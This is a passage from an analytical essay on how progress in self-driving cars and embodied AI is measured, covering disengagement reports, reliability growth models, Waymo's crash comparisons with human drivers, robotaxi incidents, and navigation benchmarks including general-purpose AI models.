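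Cruise's record shows that the bias can also hide problems. In 2023, Cruise reported no disengagements in 583,624 supervised miles, so we can be 95% confident that it averaged at least about 195,000 miles per disengagement. That year, its driverless cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, and in August the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path, and Cruise lost its driverless permits.

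The two records do not strictly contradict each other, because the driverless cars covered over 2 million miles and so had more chances to meet a rare situation. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* still contrasts the perfect report with events in San Francisco. Under the old definition, a car that stops and waits may not count as a failure or a danger, even if it blocks the street. The new rule on stranded cars covers such cases.

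### Growth models fitted to Waymo's data

Reliability growth models are a standard way to analyse software that improves during testing. Statisticians assume that the software contains many faults, which engineers repair as failures reveal them, so the distance driven between failures tends to increase. They fit a curve to the distances so far and use it to predict the next one.

Such models differ in how quickly they expect the failure rate to fall. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, did not assume that any one of them was right. They used software containing eight models and tested them on 528 of Waymo's disengagements, as follows:

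1. The data gave only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's mileage. They repeated this to check that the random placement did not affect the results.
2. After each disengagement, each model predicted the median distance to the next one, which is the distance that the cars have an even chance of exceeding.
3. They checked whether the predictions were biased. If a model gives a 10% chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, then about 10% of disengagements should come that early. The same should hold for every other percentage. Most models failed this test, some because they were too optimistic and others because they were too pessimistic.
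4. They used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions.
5. They compared the corrected models by the probabilities each had given to the distances that actually occurred.

The correction removed most of the bias and brought the models' predictions closer together. By the end, four models gave roughly the same predictions. These four were more accurate over the last part of the data than a fifth model, which remained too optimistic. Their best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

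At a constant failure rate, this corresponds to a mean of about 10,100 to 11,500 miles, and Waymo's actual figure for 2018 was 11,017. It is unclear whether this was a successful forecast. The 528 disengagements equal the total from Waymo's first three reports, which end in November 2017. If the data stopped there, the models predicted the following year very well. But Zhao and colleagues also say the data cover 51 months, which would have to run into 2018 because the reporting rule dates only from 2014. In that case, the data included some or all of the year the models appear to predict.

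Each prediction also extended only to the next disengagement. Waymo's cars drove about 3,400 miles a day in California in 2018, so each prediction covered about two days. Accuracy over such a short period is little evidence that the models could predict the next few years.

### Linear or exponential growth

Hong and colleagues fitted growth models to two years of data, from December 2017 to November 2019, for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and the Chinese-American company Pony AI. By then, the reports gave the exact date of each disengagement. Two of the models are directly relevant to whether the growth was exponential.

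In the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate at time t is

λ(t) = a / (1 + abt),

where a is the rate at the start and b determines how quickly it falls. The mean distance between failures is the inverse of this, 1/a + bt. It therefore increases by the same number of miles every year, and each doubling takes longer than the last. In the Gompertz model, the failure rate eventually falls by the same percentage every day, so the mean distance grows exponentially.

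Hong and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that is lower for models that fit the data closely with few parameters. For Waymo, the Gompertz model scored 2,769.70 and the Musa-Okumoto model 2,769.78, so 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles were not enough to distinguish exponential from linear growth. For Cruise, the Gompertz model scored 3.9 points lower, which is moderate evidence for exponential growth over those two years.

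A flexible curve that could bend at several points did better than either model for three of the four companies, and by a wide margin for Waymo and Pony AI, where progress was probably uneven. For the fourth, Zoox, the best model reduced to a constant failure rate, meaning no detectable improvement. Hong and colleagues also found no sign that some cars in a fleet needed more help than others. This suggests the failures came from something the cars shared, such as their software, rather than from a few faulty vehicles.

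Hong and colleagues judged their models' fit on the same 24 months of data they had used to fit them, so later reports provide a harder test. Zoox averaged 1,686 miles between disengagements over those two years. A constant rate predicts about the same for 2020, and the actual figure was 1,627. But Zoox reported 177,602 miles between disengagements in 2023, based on only four disengagements, and 60,682 in 2025.

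Waymo's average distance between human interventions grew by 20% from 2018 to 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about 15,900 miles in 2020 and 19,000 in 2021. The actual distance was nearly twice the projection in 2020 and less than half of it in 2021. A growth model can reflect past repairs, but it doesn't include a company's plans to change its vehicles or move to another city.

Zhao and colleagues warn that using the disengagement rate to judge safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it encourages companies to improve the rate instead of the car. The rate depends on the driving software, the safety driver's attention, and any separate system that brings the car to a safe stop, all of which can change at once. They recommend using growth models to plan tests, where a poor forecast wastes time and money, but not to decide whether a car is safe enough.

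### Tesla and the comparison with other AI tasks

California's figures do not include Tesla's supervised system, Full Self-Driving, because Tesla did not have to report disengagements for a level 2 system. METR estimated the system's progress using Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two third-party apps.

METR converted the distances to times so that it could compare driving with tasks such as programming. It first removed software versions with few city or highway miles, and adjusted the rest as if each had driven equal distances in cities and on highways. It then assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways to get an average time between disengagements, and multiplied this by ln 2 to get the half-success length.

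If a hypothetical version averages 100 miles between disengagements in cities and 200 on highways, its failure rate over equal distances of each is the average of 1/100 and 1/200 per mile, or one disengagement every 133 miles. Driving half of that distance at 30 mph and half at 60 mph takes 3 hours 20 minutes. Multiplying that time by ln 2, or 0.693, gives 2 hours 19 minutes.

The assumed speeds and the factor of ln 2 multiply every version's result by the same amount, so they affect this length but not its growth rate. METR's estimate of about 0.6 doublings a year (one every 20 months, or growth of about 52% a year) therefore applies to both the distance and the time between disengagements.

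METR found much faster growth in programming, mathematics contests and science questions, where the length of task that AI models could complete in half of attempts was doubling every two to six months. Models that operate a computer through its screen could manage only much shorter tasks, but were improving at similar rates. A thousandfold increase would take nearly 17 years at Tesla's rate, compared with 20 months to five years at the other rates.

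The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is uneven. Tesla's results come from public roads, while all the others come from benchmarks. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, and also easier to improve on because developers can run and score them easily. It does not know whether progress on real tasks in those fields is equally fast, so Tesla's slower growth may partly reflect the difference between tests and the real world. METR also calculated the other lengths with a different statistical method, often from estimates of how long the tasks take people.

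Tesla's data may understate improvement, because owners choose where to use the system and may come to trust it in harder places. METR sees a bigger problem in that Tesla is probably far behind Waymo, so its record may not represent the best self-driving cars. METR could not use Waymo instead because Waymo does not publish the data needed for the calculation. Waymo has reported thousands of miles between disengagements since long before it had significant revenue from driverless rides, and METR was unsure how to interpret those figures.

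## Crash records of cars with no driver

Driverless cars have no disengagements, so crashes are the main public evidence of how reliable they are. Companies have less freedom to choose which crashes to report than they had with disengagements, and human drivers' crashes provide a benchmark.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, but not how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage and most other companies do not, so Waymo's crash rate is the only one that outsiders can calculate with much confidence.

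### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Comparing two rates is harder, because people report far fewer of their crashes than robotaxi companies do and drive on a different mix of roads. Waymo corrects for this as follows:

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports to NHTSA. An injury crash is one in which anyone allegedly got hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which the car was legally parked, because police data do not count such vehicles either.
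2. It takes human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, and divides them by the miles people drove there. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
3. It counts the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A robotaxi's record is like that of one driver, so one crash per 100 miles is the fair comparison. Across the United States, this choice raises the human rate for all police-reported crashes from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.
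4. It weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight in its centre. If people do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, the city's average is 3.2. A robotaxi that drives equally in both areas should have a benchmark of 5.
5. It adjusts for injury crashes that nobody reports. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of them, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68.

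Without the last adjustment, Waymo's current reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and its cars have 82% fewer of those too.

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for location but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

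Counts of very minor crashes are too unreliable to compare. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported between vehicles or with objects, the speed of each vehicle involved changed by less than 1 mph, and few people would report such a bump. The reporting rules have also changed. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report crashes that caused any damage. Now, if nobody is hurt and the damage is no more than $1,000, they must report a crash only if their car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Waymo (2025) therefore stopped comparing its total number of crashes with a human benchmark. The change should not affect counts of injury and airbag crashes, which companies must still report.

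### Waymo's record to June 2026

Over its 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is an average of one injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 265,000 miles for the benchmark.

The reduction is larger for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, at 95%. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had. Since 55 is 95% of about 58, its cars must have had about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

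### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. The researchers allowed for unreported human crashes by removing robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported, rather than by raising the human crash rate.

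The researchers first discarded duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Any crash that set off an airbag counted. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the crash did not count. Of 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymos.

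On this measure, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. That estimate is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS researchers found a reduction of 81%, which is consistent with Waymo's figure of 82%.

The two comparisons agree much less well on individual cities.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Reduction in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
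|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | – |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% |

Waymo's crash rate varies between cities by a factor of less than two, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three. The reduction calculated for each city therefore depends largely on the benchmark, and an error in the benchmark would change it substantially.

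The largest disagreement is over San Francisco. Waymo has noted that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look safer in the IIHS comparison. But the same problem should affect Los Angeles, where the IIHS researchers found a reduction of 71%, so it can't fully explain the disagreement. Austin's result comes from a small sample.

The IIHS study's method is independent, but the companies supplied the mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also warn in *Rise of the machines* that reading every report by hand will become impossible as the fleets grow.

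### Whether the cars are getting safer

Every figure Waymo publishes covers all its driverless miles so far, so older crashes obscure recent changes in the crash rate. Subtracting the crash and mileage totals in one release from those in a later one, then dividing crashes by miles, gives the rate for the miles between them.

By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127.2 million miles, with 0.74 injury crashes per million, or about 94 crashes. By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles at 0.67 per million, or about 182 crashes. In between, its cars therefore had about 88 crashes in 144.1 million miles:

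88 / 144.1 = 0.61 per million miles.

This is 18% below the earlier rate, a larger improvement than the change from 0.74 to 0.67 suggests. However, the human benchmark needs the same treatment. It was 3.97 in September 2025 and 3.77 in June 2026, which means human drivers would have had about 505 injury crashes over the first distance and 1,023 over the whole. The benchmark for the miles in between is

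(1,023 − 505) / 144.1 = 3.59 per million miles.

The benchmark also fell, by 9%. It depends on where Waymo's cars drive, so a larger share of their driving must have been in places where people have fewer crashes. In San Francisco, the benchmark dropped from 7.91 to 6.71. Waymo joined up its service areas around the Bay (Waymo, 2026), which probably added quieter streets. Safer surroundings therefore explain about half of the fall in Waymo's crash rate. That rate was 81% lower than human drivers' for the earlier miles and 83% lower for the later ones.

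Waymo first included Atlanta in its figures in the March 2026 release. Atlanta's high human benchmark hides some of the shift to safer streets elsewhere. Without Atlanta, Waymo's rate for the later miles is 0.60 and the human benchmark is 3.41, and the shift to safer streets accounts for roughly 70% of the fall in Waymo's rate.

Waymo also publishes its percentage reductions to two decimal places, so readers can calculate the number of crashes more precisely and separate the quarters. For example, 841 fewer crashes is an 82.12% reduction from 1,024, which leaves 183 for Waymo, one more than the estimate above.

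| Period | Miles added | Waymo's injury crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 | 3.69 | 83% |
| January–March 2026, plus Atlanta's earlier miles | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 | 3.95 | 83% |
| April–June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 3.18 | 83% |

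Waymo's crash rate and the benchmark both fell by about a fifth between the last two quarters. Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark was the same in all three quarters. It seems to have been similar two years earlier, when Waymo's first release covered 22 million miles. *Waymo debuts new data hub to showcase its safety* (Gopal, 2024) reports an 84% reduction in airbag crashes at that time, compared with 82% in June 2026.

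The margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Comparing 94 crashes with 88 gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in Waymo's crash rate that runs from a 38% fall to a 10% rise. Relative to the benchmark, the interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a fifth. The midpoints of the earlier and later miles are roughly a year apart, in early 2025 and early 2026. The figures are therefore consistent with no improvement relative to human drivers, but not with a crash rate that halves every year.

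Waymo's driving could have improved even if its crash reduction relative to the human benchmark stayed steady. Its cars moved into new areas and started serving airports during this period, and the benchmark adjusts for such changes only as far as they affect human drivers. It doesn't account for the added difficulty of, for example, a junction that is easy for people but may be hard for the software.

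Serious injuries provide some evidence of improvement. The releases imply about three such crashes by September 2025 and still three by June 2026, although human drivers would have had about 28 more over the miles driven in between. If Waymo's risk had stayed constant, there would be a 10% chance of all three crashes happening in the earlier miles. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports, which it has to request, so it may add some recent crashes later.

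### Who hits whom

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
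| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% |

About half of Waymo's injury crashes up to June 2026 were front-to-rear collisions, compared with a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. The Waymo was probably in front in most of these collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. (The crash types in the table add up to slightly less than the total.)

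The written crash reports show a similar pattern. A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI read 78 reports of driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. According to the resulting article, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of the crashes. In half of those, the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a traffic light. In 12 other crashes, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, another road user crashed into a moving one.

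A moving Waymo hit someone and may have been partly at fault in only one of the 78 crashes. The car braked from 17 to 6 mph before striking a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo wrote the descriptions, so they may favour its cars, but it is fairly hard to misrepresent who hit whom.

Most of the mistakes the journalist found involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Under Waymo's rules, this crash does not count in the comparison with human drivers because neither vehicle touched the Waymo.

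Because other drivers cause most of the crashes, the total rate has become a poor measure of how fast the software is improving. If Waymo's mistakes caused 10% of its injury crashes and it halved those mistakes, the total would fall by only 5%, too little to detect among 88 crashes. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones, its overall reduction would rise only from 82% to 91%. It may be able to prevent some front-to-rear crashes by braking more predictably. In at least one case, a driver ran into a Waymo that had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have been there.

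### Mileage growth has slowed

Waymo's cumulative mileage rose from 22 million miles in June 2024 to 50 million that December, 127 million in September 2025 and 271 million in June 2026, doubling about every six and a half months.

The miles driven in each quarter show a different recent trend. Waymo averaged about 14 million miles a quarter in the second half of 2024 and 26 million in the first nine months of 2025. The next three quarters, leaving out Atlanta because its earlier miles all entered the total at once, were as follows:

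- October to December 2025: 43.6 million miles
- January to March 2026: 44.5 million miles
- April to June 2026: 47.5 million miles

In the first half of 2026, the cumulative total for these four cities still grew by 54%, fast enough to double in ten months. But quarterly mileage rose only 9% over the same period, a rate that would double it in about four years. In Phoenix, quarterly mileage fell slightly. Waymo reported over 4 million miles a week both when it released its December data and in June 2026.

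Quarterly mileage is a better guide to current growth than cumulative mileage, which would keep rising at a constant rate even if the fleet never grew again. However, these figures cover only the cities with enough driving for a comparison, so they exclude any growth in Waymo's newer markets.

### Why deaths take so long to measure

Fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers, so a very large fleet would need years to produce reliable statistics. RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven nearly that distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw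 the rider into the path of another car, and the rider later died. After one death, a fleet would need 435 million miles to show the same thing, regardless of who was at fault.

Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. An estimate accurate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, because the margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take more than 40 years at Waymo's current pace.

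A fleet's safety advantage over human drivers is easier to show when it is large. Over 600 million miles, human drivers would average 6.5 deaths, with a 4% chance of two or fewer. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would average 1.3 deaths, with an 86% chance of two or fewer. Waymo could reach 600 million miles in early 2028 if it keeps driving about 50 million a quarter.

The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes country roads and freeways. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes but says it has not driven enough for a meaningful comparison, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. It has tested its software on simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can provide evidence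 much sooner than driving, but only about the kinds of crashes that human drivers already have.

### Remote help

Waymo's cars can request information from remote workers when their software has low confidence about what is happening around them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the cars are "highly automated" rather than autonomous (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

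Waymo's crash rate depends on both the software and the remote workers who assist it. This does not weaken the comparison with human drivers, because passengers care about the safety of the whole service. But it does make progress in navigation harder to measure, because the crash data do not show how often the cars request help, which would be the closest equivalent to a disengagement rate. If the cars needed help half as often as a year earlier, the crash rate might not change.

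### The freeway suspensions of 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. In May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide after several of its cars had driven into construction zones. It made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

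Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California's freeways, it must show regulators that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

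None of this affects the crash comparison. Waymo said the November incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. But a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone has still failed at navigation, and a similar failure could later kill a road worker.

The suspensions also show that a rare situation can remain difficult for decades. In 1995, VaMP's safety driver had to take over at construction sites on the Autobahn. Waymo's cars have far better sensors and probably handle most construction sites without trouble. But a site's layout can change overnight, so a map may be out of date, and Waymo's first attempt to fix the problem lasted only a few months.

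### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has driven much less without a person in the car. In July 2026, its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" included every injury, this would be weak evidence, because at Austin's benchmark rate human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have a 29% chance of none.

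By the end of September, Tesla's driverless mileage had reached nearly 3.2 million kilometres, or 2 million miles, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. It was therefore doubling about once a month, but from a very small base, since Waymo covers that distance in about half a week. Tesla's growth also came from putting more cars into service, so it does not show how quickly their driving improved.

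Two million miles would be enough for a first comparison with human drivers, who would have about six or seven injury crashes over that distance in Austin. At its Austin rate, Waymo would have one. But Tesla blacks out the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders cannot check which vehicle hit the other.

Tesla started using the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi, for its Austin service in September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months. Four of them happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver on board. These counts do not give a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage.

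Motorhead, a blogger critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that the robotaxis' crashes have been rising faster than their mileage. With so few crashes, such a trend could easily be due to chance. Motorhead also found five cases in the NHTSA reports in which a remote operator had intervened.

Some of Tesla's possible failures, like some of Waymo's, involve no crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which number about 1,000, break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA began evaluating the petition in October 2026 and lists no related crashes.

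### Chinese robotaxis

China's largest services have driven distances closer to Waymo's. In February 2026, Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, said it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. Waymo had driven about 171 million by the end of 2025.

The safety of the Chinese cars is unknown, because the government does not publish data on their crashes. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove posts from the public that report problems. The few crashes that foreign journalists have covered are therefore not a representative sample, and their low number is not evidence that the cars are safe.

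In early April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Cars that share software or a network connection can all fail at the same moment, which human drivers do not. The margins of error for robotaxi crash rates assume that crashes are independent, so a fleet could have an excellent record for years and still carry a risk of simultaneous failure that doesn't appear in that record.

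## Fixed benchmarks and scaling experiments

Waymo's crash rate fell partly because its cars moved to quieter streets, and a company's disengagement figures could change whenever it introduced a new vehicle. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every program the same recordings or simulated buildings and the same scoring rule, even if developers test years apart. A better score must then come from better algorithms, more data or more training, unless the developers tuned their program to the test.

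### Position error

In 2012, researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago published KITTI, a set of recordings they had made from a car. In its localisation test, a program has to work out the car's path from camera images or lidar scans alone. The program's score is its drift, which is the error in position as a percentage of the distance travelled, averaged over stretches of 100 to 800 metres.

The best early programs drifted by about 2.4%. By 2015, V-LOAM, which combined a camera with lidar, had cut this to 0.75%, and in 2022 SOFT2 reached 0.53% with cameras alone. The error halved about every 21 months up to 2015, but at the later rate, halving it would take 14 years.

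With a drift of 0.53%, a car's estimated position is off by more than five metres after a kilometre, which is more than the width of a lane. Driverless cars therefore correct their estimates with a map. Reducing drift further probably makes little difference to a car that does this every few metres, so KITTI's drift score is no longer a useful guide to progress in driving.

### Virtual robots and cars

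KITTI is an open-loop test, because the program works from a recording and cannot affect where the car goes. In a closed-loop test, the program's actions change what happens next, so one mistake can lead to another. Habitat, a simulator from Facebook's AI laboratory, lets virtual robots move through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. In its simplest task, the robot is given the direction and distance to a point in an unfamiliar building and has to reach it.

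Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2020), in *DD-PPO*, nearly solved this task by training a neural network for 2.5 billion steps, but their robot had a perfect position sensor, which real robots lack indoors. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, tested robots with and without this sensor. With it, the robot succeeded 99.8% of the time despite noisy cameras and imprecise movements, so the main remaining difficulty was working out the robot's position without the sensor. The best earlier program had succeeded only 71.7% of the time without it. Partsey and colleagues raised this to 94% by improving how the robot estimated its own movement from camera images.

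The CARLA Leaderboard is a closed-loop driving test set in simulated towns. A route's score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but commits both offences scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The best average score rose from about 25 in 2020 to about 80 in 2023, so the shortfall from a perfect score halved about every 19 months. The organisers have since introduced a version with longer routes and harder situations, and its scores are not comparable with those from the original.

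Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI models now reach top scores within months on some tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years.

### Following written directions

In Room-to-Room, a virtual robot has to follow written directions, such as a route from the kitchen through a small living area to the bedroom on the left. The original version let the robot jump between fixed viewpoints. In the continuous version, it moves in small steps and can get stuck on furniture. It succeeds if it decides to stop within 3 metres of the destination, measured along a walkable path.

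*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 40 results on the continuous version. The table shows the best success rate published each year for three kinds of system.

| Year | Trained to navigate, all-round view | Trained to navigate, single camera | No navigation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59.0% | – | – |
| 2024 | 61.0% | 41.9% | 16.3% |
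| 2025 | 67.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| 2026 | 72.1% | 66.3% | 81.3% |

The failure rate of trained systems with an all-round view fell from 41% to 28% in three years, a halving time of 5.4 years. The rate for those with a single camera halved in about two and a half years. The systems in the last column rely mostly on general-purpose AI models without special training for the test. Their failure rate fell from 84% to 19% in two years, halving about every 11 months.

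The 2026 result in that column comes from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model made by OpenAI. Dai and colleagues gave it only two commands to use. One returned the current view from a single camera, and the other carried out a list of movements, such as rolling forward 25 centimetres or turning 15 degrees. The model had no map, depth measurements or coordinates, and had to decide for itself when to look and when to stop.

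GPT-6 Astra's nine-point lead over the trained systems is less certain than it appears in the table. Developers tested the trained systems on the full set of routes in unfamiliar buildings, while Dai and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 100 of them. The choice of routes alone gives its success rate a standard error of up to about four percentage points. The lead is probably too large to be chance, unless those routes are easier than the rest. OpenAI may also have trained the model on navigation data, possibly including public data from this benchmark, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

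The model also reached its destinations fairly directly. Navigation researchers measure this by weighting each success by the length of the shortest route divided by that of the route taken. If the shortest route is 10 metres and the robot travels 16, the trip counts as 10/16, or 0.63, of a success. On this measure GPT-6 Astra scored 71.5%, compared with 66.6% for the best trained system.

### Separating new models from new methods

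Most general-purpose models before GPT-6 Astra worked inside a program that researchers had designed for navigation. Such a program might propose places to go next or record the route. Researchers have tried several of these programs with more than one model, so we can estimate how much the model and the program each contributed. All the scores below are for the same 100 routes.

| Navigation program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
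|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT (2024) | 7% | – | – |
| SmartWay (2025) | 29% | – | 44% |
| EvoNav (2026) | 30% | 43% | – |
| LaViRA (2026) | 36% | 38% | – |
| AgenticNav (2026) | – | 49% | 55% |

The navigation program and the model it used both made a large difference to the success rate. With GPT-4o, better navigation programs raised the rate from 7% to 36% in two years. With SmartWay, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.5 raised it from 29% to 44%. The effect of a newer model varied from 2 to 15 percentage points.

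The jump from 55% to 81% with GPT-6 Astra probably came mostly from the model, because Dai and colleagues gave it almost no help with navigation. They did allow it a great deal of reasoning, and with reasoning set to medium it succeeded on 76% of the routes.

Researchers designed the earlier programs for navigation, and improvements depended on the effort that went into that task. A general-purpose model can improve at navigation because its developer spends more on training it for other purposes. Progress could therefore be faster than the history of navigation research suggests, but it would also depend on how quickly general-purpose models improve.

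### What the remaining failures look like

Dai and colleagues ran the 100 routes six times, three at the medium setting and three at the highest. GPT-6 Astra succeeded all six times on 62 routes, failed all six times on eight, and had mixed results on 30. If all the routes had been equally hard, it would have succeeded all six times on only about 23. The failures were therefore concentrated on particular routes, much as the Volkswagen van's takeovers clustered on certain parts of its suburban route.

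In each of the three runs at the highest setting, between five and eight failures ended more than 10 metres from the destination. On one route, the directions described a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. The model found a fireplace and some pale seating and reported that it had arrived, but it was 14.5 metres away. On another route, it tried to move forward eight times while the picture stayed the same, and ended 35 metres from its destination after using all 500 permitted movements.

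The test also does not measure speed. The virtual robot had up to 40 minutes for each route, and the simulation paused while the model computed its next action. Dai and colleagues say that the model's cost and slow responses limit its practical use.

### Language models in control of a humanoid

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in November 2026, describes a test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and a camera in its head. In one of the ten tasks, the robot has to walk to a goal without moving a package. Each model practised a task five times and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

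All nine models succeeded in all ten of their navigation attempts. From these 90 successes, we can be 95% confident only that the average failure rate in such scenes was below about 3.3%. The task was too easy to distinguish between the models, and repeating it in later versions of the test cannot measure improvement.

The same robots did much worse at handling objects. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across all ten tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together put only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

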